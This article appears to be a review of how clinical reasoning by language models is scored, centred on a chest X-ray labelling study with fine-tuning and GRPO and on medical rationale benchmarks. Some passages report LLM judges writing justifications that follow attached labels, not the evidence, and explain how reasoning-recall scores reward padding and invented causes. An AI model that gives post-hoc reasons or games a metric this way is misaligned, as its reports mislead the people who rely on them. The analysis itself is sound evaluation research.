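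Doctors themselves may disagree about whether a phrase argues for a label. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared an automated grader with three physicians on 1,296 judgments, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The grader's kappa with the physicians' majority was 0.861, while individual physicians averaged 0.810 against a reference based on their colleagues. But the physicians' kappas were lower on whether a response had applied the evidence (0.48 to 0.69) than on whether it had matched the evidence (0.64 to 0.81). Restoring the missing item about leading to the answer would probably create the same problem, since there might be no firm human standard to test the judge against.

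LLM judges do worst at noticing what a text leaves out. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could tell when chatbot answers to patients' questions omitted information that mattered for safety. It measured performance with AUC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Chance is 0.5, and the judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66. In one of the two datasets, GPT-4.1 had marked the omissions using clinicians' criteria. In the other, clinicians had marked them, and no judge scored above 0.56.

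"Completeness" in that study is much more open-ended than comprehensiveness in the chest X-ray study. DeLucia and colleagues' judges had to work out what a good doctor would have added, out of everything a doctor might say. GPT-4o only has to identify which of 13 listed diseases a text mentions, and a simple program can then check which predicted labels are missing. The poor results are a reason to prefer Wei and colleagues' indirect procedure to asking a judge whether a rationale is complete.

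A judge can also be lenient overall. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four LLM judges were more permissive than the stricter of two independent clinicians. The clinicians agreed only moderately with each other (kappa of 0.47), so some of that gap reflects one clinician's unusual strictness. The study also warns that several judges can agree and still be wrong. GPT-4o and Gemini agree about the effect of reinforcement learning, which makes that result more dependable, but both could be giving credit to the same bad explanations.

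Judges may also favour their own writing, and *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that this can distort comparisons even when overall agreement with humans looks high. In the main chest X-ray comparison, GPT-4o graded rationales written by the small models, not its own text. But in one variant, the small models learned from 200 reports with explanations by GPT-4o, and GPT-4o then graded the results. The published Gemini scores do not include that variant.

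Because agreement varies so much with the question, a single reliability figure for a judge would not be very useful. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends comparing an LLM judge with physicians separately on each criterion, and cites a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. For chest X-ray rationales, that would mean testing the support marks and the target diseases separately. Two of the test sets have only 50 reports each, so a radiologist could feasibly check either one in full.

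### Changing the prompt

Small changes to a judge's instructions can greatly alter its scores. A review by Genovese and colleagues describes a study in which GPT-4o graded medical answers on a scale from 0 to 3. Its average error compared with a clinician was 1.20 with the first prompt, 0.94 after the researchers added worked examples, and 0.62 after they added detailed guidelines. But in another study in the review, adding examples made GPT-4o worse at grading summaries of patient records. The single example in Wei and colleagues' prompt may or may not help, and they don't report results without it.

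A prompt can also make a judge more likely to give a certain verdict without making it better at telling cases apart. When DeLucia and colleagues added examples and an instruction to search for omissions, GPT-5 Mini's F1 for finding incomplete answers on one dataset rose from 0.54 to 0.67, but its AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58. The model was flagging more answers as incomplete, which raised F1 because most answers in that dataset were incomplete. With Llama 3.3-70B, the same change raised F1 from 0.07 to 0.61, but AUC only from 0.53 to 0.63.

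A prompt that leads the judge to identify more diseases in each phrase can raise reasoning recall and comprehensiveness but never lower them. Gemini's looser prompt may have raised both scores this way. Scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same judge with the same prompt.

### Whether the judge's reasons explain its verdict

An LLM judge can agree with a clinician that an answer is incomplete but give different reasons. DeLucia and colleagues compared the omissions that a judge and a clinician cited when both had called an answer incomplete. The omissions fully matched in only 24.6% of cases and had nothing in common in 30.2%. In one case, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician objected that the answer didn't warn against weights that could drop on her abdomen, while the judge cited the lack of a list of warning signs and of conditions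 that would make exercise unsafe. GPT-5 Mini did the matching, so these percentages also depend on an LLM judge, although the researchers guided it with examples they had annotated by hand.

A judge's reasons can also follow its verdict instead of producing it. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had LLMs compare pairs of summaries, one by an LLM and one by older software. They kept the texts the same and changed only the attached labels, which could be absent, correct, swapped or meaningless, so any systematic change in the rankings or explanations must have come from the labels. The judges substantially adapted their justifications to the labels. Making the judge first write down its evidence, with quotations, and then score only from those notes reduced the problem markedly. The summaries weren't medical, but the effect doesn't seem specific to their subject.

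In the chest X-ray study, the output template has no field for GPT-4o's reasons, although the worked example briefly justifies some of its support marks, for instance by citing the sentence in the report that confirms the pneumonia. A reviewer who sees that GPT-4o marked a phrase as supported therefore can't tell which part of the report it relied on.

The predicted list could act as a cue, as the labels do in Tapwal and colleagues' work. M is supposed to depend only on the rationale, but GPT-4o is given the predictions while it names the target diseases. It might interpret a vague phrase like "changes at the left base" as atelectasis or pneumonia depending on which is on the list. Giving the judge the same report and rationale with a different predicted list would test this. If the target diseases changed, the judge would be creating part of the agreement between rationale and labels that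 comprehensiveness measures.

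## What the scores showed when models were fine-tuned on radiology reports

Training a model only on labels does not teach it to explain them. In the abstract of their study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 30 April 2026, Wei and colleagues claim that supervised fine-tuning makes small models more accurate but "can degrade reasoning", and that reinforcement learning then improves both. The evidence about reasoning comes mostly from two scores, reasoning recall and reasoning comprehensiveness. These show clear damage in only one of the three main models, and the later improvement has several possible explanations.

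### Training on labels, then on rewards

The researchers did not formally check GPT-4o's labels for the 2,000 MIMIC-CXR training reports, because those labels were used only for training. GPT-4o's results on the test reports give some idea of the labels' quality. On MIMIC-CXR it found 90.7% of the true labels, but only 75.8% of the labels it assigned were correct. On MIDRC the figures were 98.4% and 66.7%. The small models were therefore trained on the output of a model that assigns too many labels.

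In the supervised stage, where every reasoning field was blank, the models went through the data once. GRPO then used the same reports and labels, with this reward:

reward = 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × format

Accuracy is the average of label precision and label recall, and an empty or merely repeated rationale gets 0 for format.

Suppose a report's labels are edema and pleural effusion, and two outputs both predict edema and pneumonia. Precision and recall are 1/2, so each output gets 0.4 for accuracy. If one output also gets full marks for format, its total is 0.6, while the other, with an empty rationale, stays at 0.4. GRPO therefore trains the model to write some rationale. Once every output in the group has one, they all get the same format score, and only their predicted labels can make their total scores differ.

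Rewarding accurate labels could indirectly improve the rationales. The model generates its reasoning before its answer, so a careful reading of the report could lead to better labels and a higher reward. This is the idea behind DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose training method the researchers adapted.

The prompts also differed between stages. GRPO and the final tests used a prompt with an example of a completed reasoning field, while the supervised stage used one without an example. Only the models with GRPO had therefore been trained on the test prompt, which could explain some of the difference between them and the models with only supervised training.

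### Five answers become one rationale

After the majority vote on the labels, the untuned model merged the five rationales into one. It was instructed to focus on explaining the final disease list, to rely mostly on evidence from the report, and not to make anything up. But its prompt contained only the five rationales and the list, so it had to rely on what the rationales claimed about the report and couldn't check whether those claims were right.

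Merging can also hide missing rationales. Under the merging prompt, the output should be empty only if all five rationales are empty. If a model wrote a rationale 30% of the time, independently in each answer, 83% of reports would have at least one rationale among the five answers. The real answers were probably less independent, because the researchers used a low temperature, which keeps the model close to its most likely output.

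The vote affected accuracy too. On MIMIC-CXR, the average F1 of LLaMA's individual answers fell slightly after GRPO, from 0.752 to 0.740, but the F1 of its voted labels rose from 0.78 to 0.83. Wei and colleagues attribute this kind of benefit to the greater variety of answers that the vote can draw on after GRPO. The average F1 of individual answers rose for Qwen, from 0.651 to 0.700, and for Phi-3, from 0.570 to 0.695.

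### The scores at each stage

A radiologist and a domain expert annotated the 100 MIMIC-CXR test reports, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 before they resolved their disagreements. The two 50-report sets, NIH-CXR and MIDRC, come from an earlier study. The tables below give the scores with GPT-4o as the judge. Brackets show 95% intervals from resampling the test reports 1,000 times.

**Reasoning recall**

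| Test set | Model | Untuned | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Qwen | 0.435 | 0.456 (0.376–0.541) | 0.725 (0.660–0.793) |
| MIMIC-CXR | LLaMA | 0.171 | 0.000 | 0.647 (0.556–0.739) |
| MIMIC-CXR | Phi-3 | 0.400 | 0.715 (0.660–0.773) | 0.714 (0.644–0.785) |
| NIH-CXR | Qwen | 0.462 | 0.650 (0.518–0.779) | 0.792 (0.713–0.870) |
| NIH-CXR | LLaMA | 0.208 | 0.000 | 0.567 (0.430–0.702) |
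| NIH-CXR | Phi-3 | 0.525 | 0.625 (0.508–0.735) | 0.692 (0.606–0.773) |
| MIDRC | Qwen | 0.362 | 0.529 (0.419–0.636) | 0.664 (0.559–0.750) |
| MIDRC | LLaMA | 0.277 | 0.000 | 0.798 (0.685–0.894) |
| MIDRC | Phi-3 | 0.378 | 0.496 (0.387–0.607) | 0.588 (0.479–0.700) |

**Reasoning comprehensiveness**

| Test set | Model | Untuned | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Qwen | 0.742 | 0.661 (0.537–0.787) | 0.922 (0.868–0.969) |
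| MIMIC-CXR | LLaMA | 0.421 | 0.000 | 0.743 (0.639–0.839) |
| MIMIC-CXR | Phi-3 | 0.606 | 0.957 (0.918–0.990) | 0.942 (0.892–0.980) |
| NIH-CXR | Qwen | 0.724 | 0.790 (0.649–0.912) | 0.916 (0.846–0.972) |
| NIH-CXR | LLaMA | 0.339 | 0.000 | 0.576 (0.425–0.727) |
| NIH-CXR | Phi-3 | 0.768 | 0.933 (0.855–0.988) | 0.976 (0.943–1.000) |
| MIDRC | Qwen | 0.839 | 0.778 (0.659–0.877) | 0.933 (0.888–0.977) |
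| MIDRC | LLaMA | 0.403 | 0.000 | 0.805 (0.696–0.903) |
| MIDRC | Phi-3 | 0.838 | 0.780 (0.678–0.864) | 0.847 (0.747–0.926) |

GRPO raised both scores for every combination of model and test set except Phi-3 on MIMIC-CXR, where they barely changed. It also raised label recall in all nine combinations and F1 in eight.

Three of the eight gains on each score are LLaMA's large, clear recovery from zero. The other five are less certain. For reasoning recall, only Qwen's intervals on MIMIC-CXR are separate before and after GRPO. For comprehensiveness, Qwen's intervals are separate on MIMIC-CXR and, narrowly, on MIDRC. A gain may still be real where the intervals overlap, because the scores before and after GRPO come from the same reports, and comparing them report by report would be more sensitive. However, resampling reports doesn't account for how much the scores would change if the researchers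 repeated the training.

### Did supervised fine-tuning damage the reasoning?

LLaMA stopped giving reasons after supervised fine-tuning. The evidence for the other two models is mixed but leans toward improvement. Their reasoning recall rose on all three test sets, with Phi-3's rising from 0.400 to 0.715 on MIMIC-CXR.

The comprehensiveness scores support the claim somewhat more, since they fell in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In three of those six, LLaMA's score fell to zero. The other three were Qwen on MIMIC-CXR and MIDRC, and Phi-3 on MIDRC, where scores fell by 6 to 8 percentage points and the intervals overlapped heavily. Over the same stage, Phi-3's comprehensiveness on MIMIC-CXR rose by 35 points. The claim that fine-tuning "can degrade reasoning" is therefore accurate, but mostly because of LLaMA's results.

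The two scores can move in opposite directions because they have different denominators. With supervised fine-tuning, Qwen's label recall on MIDRC rose from 0.143 to 0.563. Its rationales mentioned more of the true diseases, but the number of diseases it predicted grew faster than the number of those predictions its rationales mentioned.

LLaMA's collapse resembles a known problem. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers included no separate reasoning trace. This could rapidly suppress the models' reasoning traces while their answers stayed plausible. A model can reduce its training error on such examples by learning to omit reasoning, and all 2,000 examples in the chest X-ray study trained LLaMA to do so. The comparison is imperfect because LLaMA 3.1-8B is an ordinary instruction-following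 model that was never trained to produce reasoning traces as those four were.

Why LLaMA collapsed and the others didn't is unclear. It may have learned the training format most thoroughly. Supervised fine-tuning raised its F1 on MIMIC-CXR from 0.225 to about 0.78, a much bigger gain than for Qwen (0.220 to 0.64) or Phi-3 (0.428 to 0.64). If LLaMA learned the labels better than the other models did, it may also have learned to reproduce the empty field more reliably. The example in the test prompt may have been enough to get Qwen and Phi-3 to write something.

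Twist and colleagues also describe a remedy called loss masking, which leaves the missing reasoning out of the training signal so that the model learns from the labels without learning to omit the reasons. In their experiments, this preserved much of the reasoning without requiring anyone to write example traces. Loss masking would have been a useful comparison for the chest X-ray study because it addresses the empty field directly, but none of the study's five main configurations includes it.

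"Degrade reasoning" can also mean that a model reaches the right answer less often when it reasons step by step. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) found that all three fine-tuned models became less accurate on a set of maths problems, with larger losses for smaller models such as Llama-3-8B than for GPT-4. Reasoning recall and comprehensiveness can't detect this, because a model could mention every disease in its rationale while reasoning worse, or stop writing rationales but still be able to reason as well as before.

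### Accurate labels without reasons, and the reverse

After supervised fine-tuning, LLaMA's labels on MIMIC-CXR had a precision of 0.873 and a recall of 0.710, while both reasoning scores were zero. Its F1 of about 0.78 was higher than Qwen (0.729) and Phi-3 (0.712) reached even after GRPO. BioClinicalBERT, a conventional text classifier that writes no rationales, reached an F1 of 0.730. So a model can do this task fairly well without writing down its reasons.

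Untuned Qwen showed the opposite pattern on MIDRC, with an F1 of only 0.193 but a comprehensiveness of 0.839, higher than LLaMA's at any stage on any test set. Most of its predictions were wrong, but its rationales still mentioned nearly all of them. Anyone who used comprehensiveness as a general measure of quality would prefer this model to the fully trained LLaMA, which had an F1 of 0.967 on the same reports.

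The mismatch persists among the fully trained models. LLaMA has the highest F1 and the lowest comprehensiveness on all three test sets.

| Test set | Score after SFT and GRPO | LLaMA | Qwen | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | F1 | 0.826 | 0.729 | 0.712 |
| MIMIC-CXR | comprehensiveness | 0.743 | 0.922 | 0.942 |
| NIH-CXR | F1 | 0.862 | 0.824 | 0.689 |
| NIH-CXR | comprehensiveness | 0.576 | 0.916 | 0.976 |
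| MIDRC | F1 | 0.967 | 0.661 | 0.535 |
| MIDRC | comprehensiveness | 0.805 | 0.933 | 0.847 |

A hospital choosing between these models would face a trade-off. LLaMA's labels are the most reliable, but on NIH-CXR its rationales don't mention 42% of its predictions, so a clinician would have to check those against the report.

In all nine combinations, the untuned models' rationales mentioned more of the true diseases than their answer lists contained. For Qwen on MIDRC, the rationales mentioned 36% of them and the lists contained 14%. Some of those mentions may be denials that the disease was present, which can count towards reasoning recall. But the untuned models may also have identified many of the findings and left them out of their lists.

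Results from a similar project make the second explanation more plausible. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ChestPheNoT*, trained small Qwen models to extract the same 13 findings, and tested untuned models for comparison. Like the chest X-ray study, they gave each model one worked example and combined five answers by voting. The F1 scores of the same two untuned models were much higher in their study:

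| Untuned model | Reports | F1 in ChestPheNoT | F1 in Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | MIMIC-CXR | 0.690 | 0.225 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | NIH | 0.699 | 0.185 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | MIMIC-CXR | 0.565 | 0.220 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | NIH | 0.541 | 0.240 |

The test reports differed, and Yu and colleagues merged some of the labels on the NIH set, but neither difference seems big enough to explain a gap of 30 to 50 points. The prompt, or the way the researchers extracted labels from the outputs, is a more likely cause. The F1 scores of the five answers from untuned LLaMA on MIMIC-CXR ranged from 0.043 to 0.352, which is strangely wide for the same model at a low temperature. If the untuned models mainly failed to follow the answer format, comparisons with them exaggerate how much the tuned models learned about reading reports. The comparison between supervised fine-tuning and GRPO is more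 reliable because the models had learned the format by then.

### What the gains from GRPO can mean

The simplest explanation for the higher scores is that GRPO rewarded the models for writing a rationale, so they wrote one more often. This must account for a large part of LLaMA's recovery and could account for much of Qwen's. Qwen's comprehensiveness on MIMIC-CXR rose from 0.661 before GRPO to 0.922 after. The earlier model would have scored 0.661 if it had written nothing for 28% of its predicted labels and covered the rest as well as the later model did. Or Qwen might have written a rationale every time and learned to make it fuller. Counting the reports without a usable rationale at each stage would show which happened.

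More accurate labels can also raise reasoning recall, but they can't fully explain the changes. On MIMIC-CXR, Qwen's label recall rose by 12 points with GRPO, while its reasoning recall rose by 27. Phi-3's label recall rose by 14 points on the same reports, but its reasoning recall didn't rise.

The merging step might also have inflated comprehensiveness, because the merging model was given the diseases it had to explain. It didn't guarantee high coverage, since LLaMA scored only 0.576 on NIH-CXR. Every stage used the same merging prompt, so merging alone doesn't explain why the scores rose with GRPO. But it could have amplified a gain, because the merging model can do more with five incomplete rationales than with five empty ones. Scoring the separate rationales before the merge would remove this problem.

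The remaining possibility, which the researchers hoped for, is that models trained to get the labels right learn to reason better about the report. The design makes this hard to test because none of the five configurations rewarded accuracy alone or format alone. An accuracy-only run would show whether rationales improve without a direct incentive to write them, and a format-only run would show how much of the gain is possible without improvement in the predicted labels.

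Yu and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They also used supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, and their reward likewise combined the average of precision and recall with a format score. However, their supervised training data included exact quotations from the reports as evidence, so their models never learned to leave evidence out. An LLM judge assessed whether the quotations supported the labels on 200 NIH reports. GRPO left the relevance of the quotations essentially unchanged.

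That is what one would expect if a reward of this kind mainly restores missing rationales and does little for the quality of existing ones. But relevance isn't the same as coverage, and a quotation offers less room for improvement than a paragraph of free text. I would count it as mild support for the simple explanation. <br>

The same study found smaller gains in accuracy from GRPO than the chest X-ray study did. For its 3-billion-parameter model, F1 did not change on 685 MIMIC-CXR reports, rose by 1.5 points on 350 reports with a different labelling scheme, and rose by 2.3 points (interval −0.1 to 4.6) on the NIH reports. In the chest X-ray study, a Qwen model of the same size gained about 8 points on MIMIC-CXR. GRPO probably had less room to improve Yu and colleagues' model because supervised fine-tuning had already made five passes through 22,000 reports, compared with one pass through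 2,000 in the chest X-ray study.

### Two hundred written rationales instead of GRPO

If the problem is that the training examples contain no reasons, another solution could be to add them. Wei and colleagues tried this after the usual supervised stage by fine-tuning the models on the 200 reports with GPT-4o's rationales instead of using GRPO. The table shows how often each method scored higher across the nine combinations of model and test set.

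| Score | GRPO higher | Written rationales higher | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Reasoning recall | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Fine-tuning on written rationales produced higher reasoning recall than GRPO in every case except Phi-3 on MIDRC. LLaMA's score on MIMIC-CXR, for example, was 0.763 with written rationales and 0.647 with GRPO. Most of the differences are small relative to their intervals, but they give no reason to think GRPO is better at getting a model to mention the right diseases. GRPO's advantage is that it doesn't require written rationales, though getting 200 of them from GPT-4o isn't hard.

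GRPO clearly outperformed training on written rationales in some cases. On MIDRC, LLaMA's F1 was 0.967 with GRPO and 0.873 with written rationales, and the intervals don't overlap. Its comprehensiveness was also higher with GRPO, at 0.805 against 0.640. The written rationales' lead elsewhere may be partly due to using GPT-4o as the judge, since the models could have picked up phrasing from GPT-4o's examples that is easier for GPT-4o to match to a disease.

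Some of the published figures for this comparison also look wrong. For all three models trained on written rationales, the MIDRC intervals for reasoning recall match those for F1 to three decimals, probably because of a copying error. Qwen's reasoning recall and F1 are also both 0.792, so the error may extend beyond the intervals. Qwen's reported label recall on MIDRC after GRPO, 0.580, falls outside its interval of 0.587 to 0.675. These mistakes don't affect the main comparison between supervised fine-tuning and GRPO on the reasoning scores, but the eight-to-one count above partly depends on the MIDRC figures and would be six to none without them.

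### What two radiologists preferred

Two radiologists compared 50 pairs of rationales without knowing which training stage each rationale came from. The first preferred the rationale from the model trained with GRPO in 30 pairs and the other rationale in 17, with 3 ties. The second preferred the GRPO rationale in 18 pairs and the other in 11, with 21 ties.

Both radiologists leaned towards GRPO's rationales, but not by much. If neither kind of rationale were better, a split at least as uneven as the first radiologist's 30 to 17 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the second's 18 to 11 about 26% of the time. The first radiologist also chose a winner more often, in 47 pairs compared with 29. The two agreed on 20 of those 29 pairs (69%), while random choices would agree on about half.

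The radiologists' preferences reflect accuracy, which the two scores mostly do not measure. A rationale that mentions more diseases could easily be less accurate, because each extra claim could be wrong. The results show no sign that this happened, but 50 pairs are too few to tell much about how large any improvement was.

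## Recall of clinicians' reasons instead of labels

A rationale can mention every disease in a report and still give a bad reason for each one. To detect this, researchers need good reasons to compare it with, but Wei and colleagues had only labels. Other groups have collected reasoning that doctors wrote and measure how much of it appears in a model's text.

### Reasons taken from case reports

*MedCaseReasoning*, a benchmark from May 2025, takes its reference reasons from case reports, the articles in which doctors describe an unusual patient. It started with 98,994 reports and kept those containing the word "differential", because doctors who list the rival diagnoses they considered usually explain why they rejected them. OpenAI's o4-mini then split each report into the patient's details, a numbered list of reasons with quotations, and the final diagnosis. Further filtering left 14,489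 cases, 897 of them for testing.

The tested model reads the patient's details, reasons about them and names a diagnosis. Let R be the reasons in the case report and T the reasons in the model's trace, the text it writes on the way to its answer. The score for one case is

|R ∩ T| / |R|

and the reasoning recall of the model is the mean over all cases. This is the formula for reasoning recall over labels, with reasons in place of diseases.

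The paper describes a patient with psychosis who had received a liver transplant and had Wilson disease, an inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the body. The doctors diagnosed schizophrenia after ruling out three other explanations. The table shows which of these explanations two versions of LLaMA 3.1-8B recovered.

| Reason in the case report | Untuned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson disease had not returned: there was no sign of copper build-up | found | found |
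| The anti-rejection drug tacrolimus was not the cause: its level had not risen before the psychosis, which continued after the level fell | missing | found |
| No substance use or other illness could explain the symptoms | missing | found |
| **Recall** | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| **Model's diagnosis** | post-liver-transplant psychosis (wrong) | schizophrenia (right) |

The score of 1/3 helps locate the untuned model's mistake. The model checked the copper, then named the transplant as the cause without considering the patient's drugs. A score based on the diagnosis alone would only show that the answer was wrong.

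The fine-tuned model's score of 3/3 is less convincing. Its trace also rules out liver rejection from missed tacrolimus doses because the patient's tacrolimus levels were low. Missed doses would lower those levels, so the argument is backwards. This doesn't reduce the score because the case report gives no reason about rejection, so R contains nothing to compare the argument with.

### What the models scored

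DeepSeek-R1 had the highest measured recall, at 64.2%. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate model, but it has no recall score because OpenAI doesn't provide its full reasoning traces. The table gives recall alongside two measures of accuracy: how often a single attempt was correct, and how often at least one of ten attempts was.

| Model | Recall | Correct in one attempt | Correct in any of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
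| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.642 | 0.320 | 0.480 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.590 | 0.272 | 0.398 |
| m1-7b-23k | 0.495 | 0.155 | 0.291 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 0.451 | 0.161 | 0.332 |
| MedReason-8B | 0.407 | 0.248 | 0.382 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.324 | 0.174 | 0.287 |
| MedReason-8B, fine-tuned | 0.522 | 0.303 | 0.501 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.486 | 0.249 | 0.425 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.485 | 0.278 | 0.479 |

The fine-tuning used reasoning traces that the models had assembled from the reference reasons for the training cases. Recall rose by 50% for Qwen, 28% for MedReason and 8% for LLaMA relative to their starting values, an average gain of 29%. The average relative gain in accuracy over ten attempts was 41%. The paper's abstract swaps these two averages, presumably by mistake, and gives 41% for recall.

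Some of the gain in recall could come from imitating the style of case reports. A model trained on text from these reports learns to list rival diagnoses and dismiss them one by one, the same pattern as in the reference reasons. But the fine-tuned models also diagnosed more cases correctly, including in a separate set of 302 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so they probably learned more than style.

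o4-mini also judged whether each reason appeared in the trace. A physician checked 89 of its decisions, from 33 cases, and agreed with 84 (94%). That is good agreement, though it comes from one physician who was reviewing the judge's verdicts instead of reaching their own first.

### The best of ten attempts

Each model attempted each case ten times, and the researchers scored one of the ten traces. If any attempt reached the right diagnosis, they picked a trace at random from the correct ones. Otherwise they used an incorrect one.

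Scoring a correct attempt whenever there is one raises recall if correct answers tend to come with fuller reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 was right in 32% of single attempts but had at least one correct attempt in 48% of cases, so 48% of its scored traces led to a correct diagnosis. Suppose its correct traces contained 80% of the reasons and its incorrect ones 50%. Its recall would be 64% under this procedure but 60% on a single attempt, which is what a user who asks once would get.

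The scoring procedure also produces some of the correlation between recall and accuracy, because a model that is right more often has more of its correct traces scored, which would tend to raise its recall. *MedCaseReasoning* reports a correlation of r = 0.710 (p = 0.0485) and recommends measuring reasoning steps as a proxy for performance.

The correlation is also based on very few models. The table above has nine, and the published figure can be reproduced from it only by leaving out m1-7b-23k, which had fairly high recall but low accuracy. With all nine, r drops to 0.61 and p rises to about 0.08. There may have been a good reason to exclude m1, since the interval around its recall is about twice as wide as the others', which suggests that the researchers scored it on fewer cases. Still, a correlation that depends this much on one model is weak support for using recall as a proxy.

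### How length buys recall

The correlation between recall and the length of the trace was stronger, at r = 0.790 (p = 0.0196). Again, this covers only a handful of models, and longer traces could be better ones. But the formula also rewards length, because each additional statement is another chance to match something in R, and statements that match nothing don't lower the score.

Most of the reasons in R concern diagnoses that the doctors rejected, so a model could name twenty diseases for every patient, dismiss nineteen with textbook arguments, and match many of the reference reasons without paying much attention to the patient. The judge's instructions limit this a little by requiring an equivalent justification, not just the disease's name. But they also count "the patient has a fever due to a viral infection" as a match for "the patient has a fever", so a model can attach an invented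 cause to a true observation and still get credit.

Measuring precision would discourage padding, but the researchers left it out because a case report may omit valid reasons.

An older way of comparing rationales had the opposite problem with length, because it could give long rationales low scores. *FACTPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared experts' and LLMs' rationales for ratings of plain-language summaries of medical trials. It used BERTScore, which measures how similar the words of two texts are in meaning. One of Llama-2's rationales made the same point as the expert's, that the trial compared the treatment with a placebo, but scored −0.182 because it was much longer. Alpaca, a weaker model, scored well with empty rationales because it mostly repeated the wording of the rating scale, which the experts also used. On one of the five questions, its rationales scored higher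 than any other model's.

Joseph and colleagues warned against judging free-text rationales only by comparing them with a reference. LLM judges have since fixed the narrower problem of differences in wording. But a judge that searches a long text for matches no longer penalizes its length, and neither does recall on its own.

### RadRScore

*ChestX-Reasoner* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combined recall with two kinds of precision. Wei and colleagues cite it as an earlier source for their two metrics and for using GPT-4o as the evaluator, but they also describe the metrics as their own proposal.

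ChestX-Reasoner is a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. To get reference reasoning, Fan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question, its answer and the radiologist's report, and had it plan the steps that lead to the answer and fill in each step from the report. They treated any finding the report didn't mention as normal. Radiologists rated the reasoning chains for the test set from −10 to 10, with averages between 7.25 and 7.97. The researchers removed any chain that scored below 5 on any criterion.

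GPT-4o then extracts the clinical observations from three texts: the model's reasoning (O), the reference reasoning (Q) and the radiologist's report (P). The three parts of RadRScore are

factuality = |O ∩ P| / |O|

completeness = |Q ∩ O| / |Q|

effectiveness = |O ∩ Q| / |O|

and the score is their mean. Completeness is recall. Factuality and effectiveness are both forms of precision, but factuality counts observations that agree with the report, and effectiveness counts those that the reference chain needed.

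Take the invented report from the first section, which describes a right pleural effusion, a normal heart and no pneumothorax. Suppose that for some question the reference chain has three observations (right effusion, normal heart, no pneumothorax) and the model's reasoning has four:

| Model's observation | Agrees with the report? | In the reference chain? |
|---|---|---|
| Right pleural effusion | yes | yes |
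| Enlarged heart | no | no |
| No pneumothorax | yes | yes |
| No fracture | yes, since the report doesn't mention one | no |

Factuality is 3/4, completeness 2/3 and effectiveness 2/4, so RadRScore is 0.64. If the model padded its answer with three more normal findings, factuality would rise to 6/7, but effectiveness would fall to 2/7, lowering RadRScore to 0.60.

Negative findings also cause fewer problems here than in the label-based scores. "No pneumothorax" counts as an observation, so it matches a report that rules out pneumothorax and contradicts one that describes it. Fan and colleagues could therefore keep the precision score, which Wei and colleagues had dropped because of negative findings.

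Of RadRScore's three parts, only completeness closely resembles a label-based score. That score is reasoning recall, which uses the radiologists' labels in place of the reference observations. Nothing in RadRScore corresponds to reasoning comprehensiveness, since none of its parts compares the reasoning with the model's own answer. A model could get a full score for reasoning that supports an effusion even if it answered "pneumothorax".

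ChestX-Reasoner averaged 0.531, compared with 0.472 for GPT-4o and 0.349 for Qwen2VL-7B, the model it was built from. Across five kinds of question, its factuality ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Its completeness ranged only from 0.24 to 0.52, so it left out about half or more of the reference observations on every kind. GPT-4o did about as well on completeness, and ChestX-Reasoner's lead came largely from factuality, which was part of its training reward. It had also learned from reference chains made the same way as those in the test.

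Another model in the comparison, CheXagent-3B, answered nearly as well as ChestX-Reasoner on several tasks but scored close to zero for reasoning. LLaMA showed the same combination after supervised fine-tuning in the chest X-ray report study.

That study left open whether rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning, and Fan and colleagues' training experiments offer some evidence. With only answer-based reinforcement learning, their model's RadRScore was 0.343, no better than the original model's. When they first fine-tuned the model on a mixture that included written reasoning, the same kind of reinforcement learning raised the score from about 0.44 to 0.51. Adding the factuality reward raised it by only about 0.01 more. So rewards for correct answers seemed to help a model that had already seen good reasoning. This result may not apply to Wei and colleagues' models, which had seen only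 blank reasoning fields before GRPO.

### MedR-Bench

MedR-Bench separates repetition from error. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, built it from 1,453 case reports, 957 about diagnosis and 496 about treatment. GPT-4o summarised the discussion section of each report into reference steps. It also divided the tested model's reasoning into steps and sorted them into four types: restating the patient's details, repeating an earlier conclusion, saying something irrelevant, and actual reasoning. Only the last type counts as effective. With N steps in the model's reasoning, E of them effective, and M reference steps, the scores are

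efficiency = E / N

factuality = (effective steps that are correct) / E

completeness = (reference steps found in the model's reasoning) / M

The system decides whether a step is correct by searching the web and comparing the step with what it finds. A valid argument can therefore count as correct even if it isn't in the case report, which avoids the problem that kept MedCaseReasoning from measuring precision. The web pages may be wrong, or irrelevant to the particular patient. Human evaluators checked 100 judgments of each kind and found that 98% were right on efficiency, 99% on factuality and 90% on completeness, which requires matching steps with a reference.

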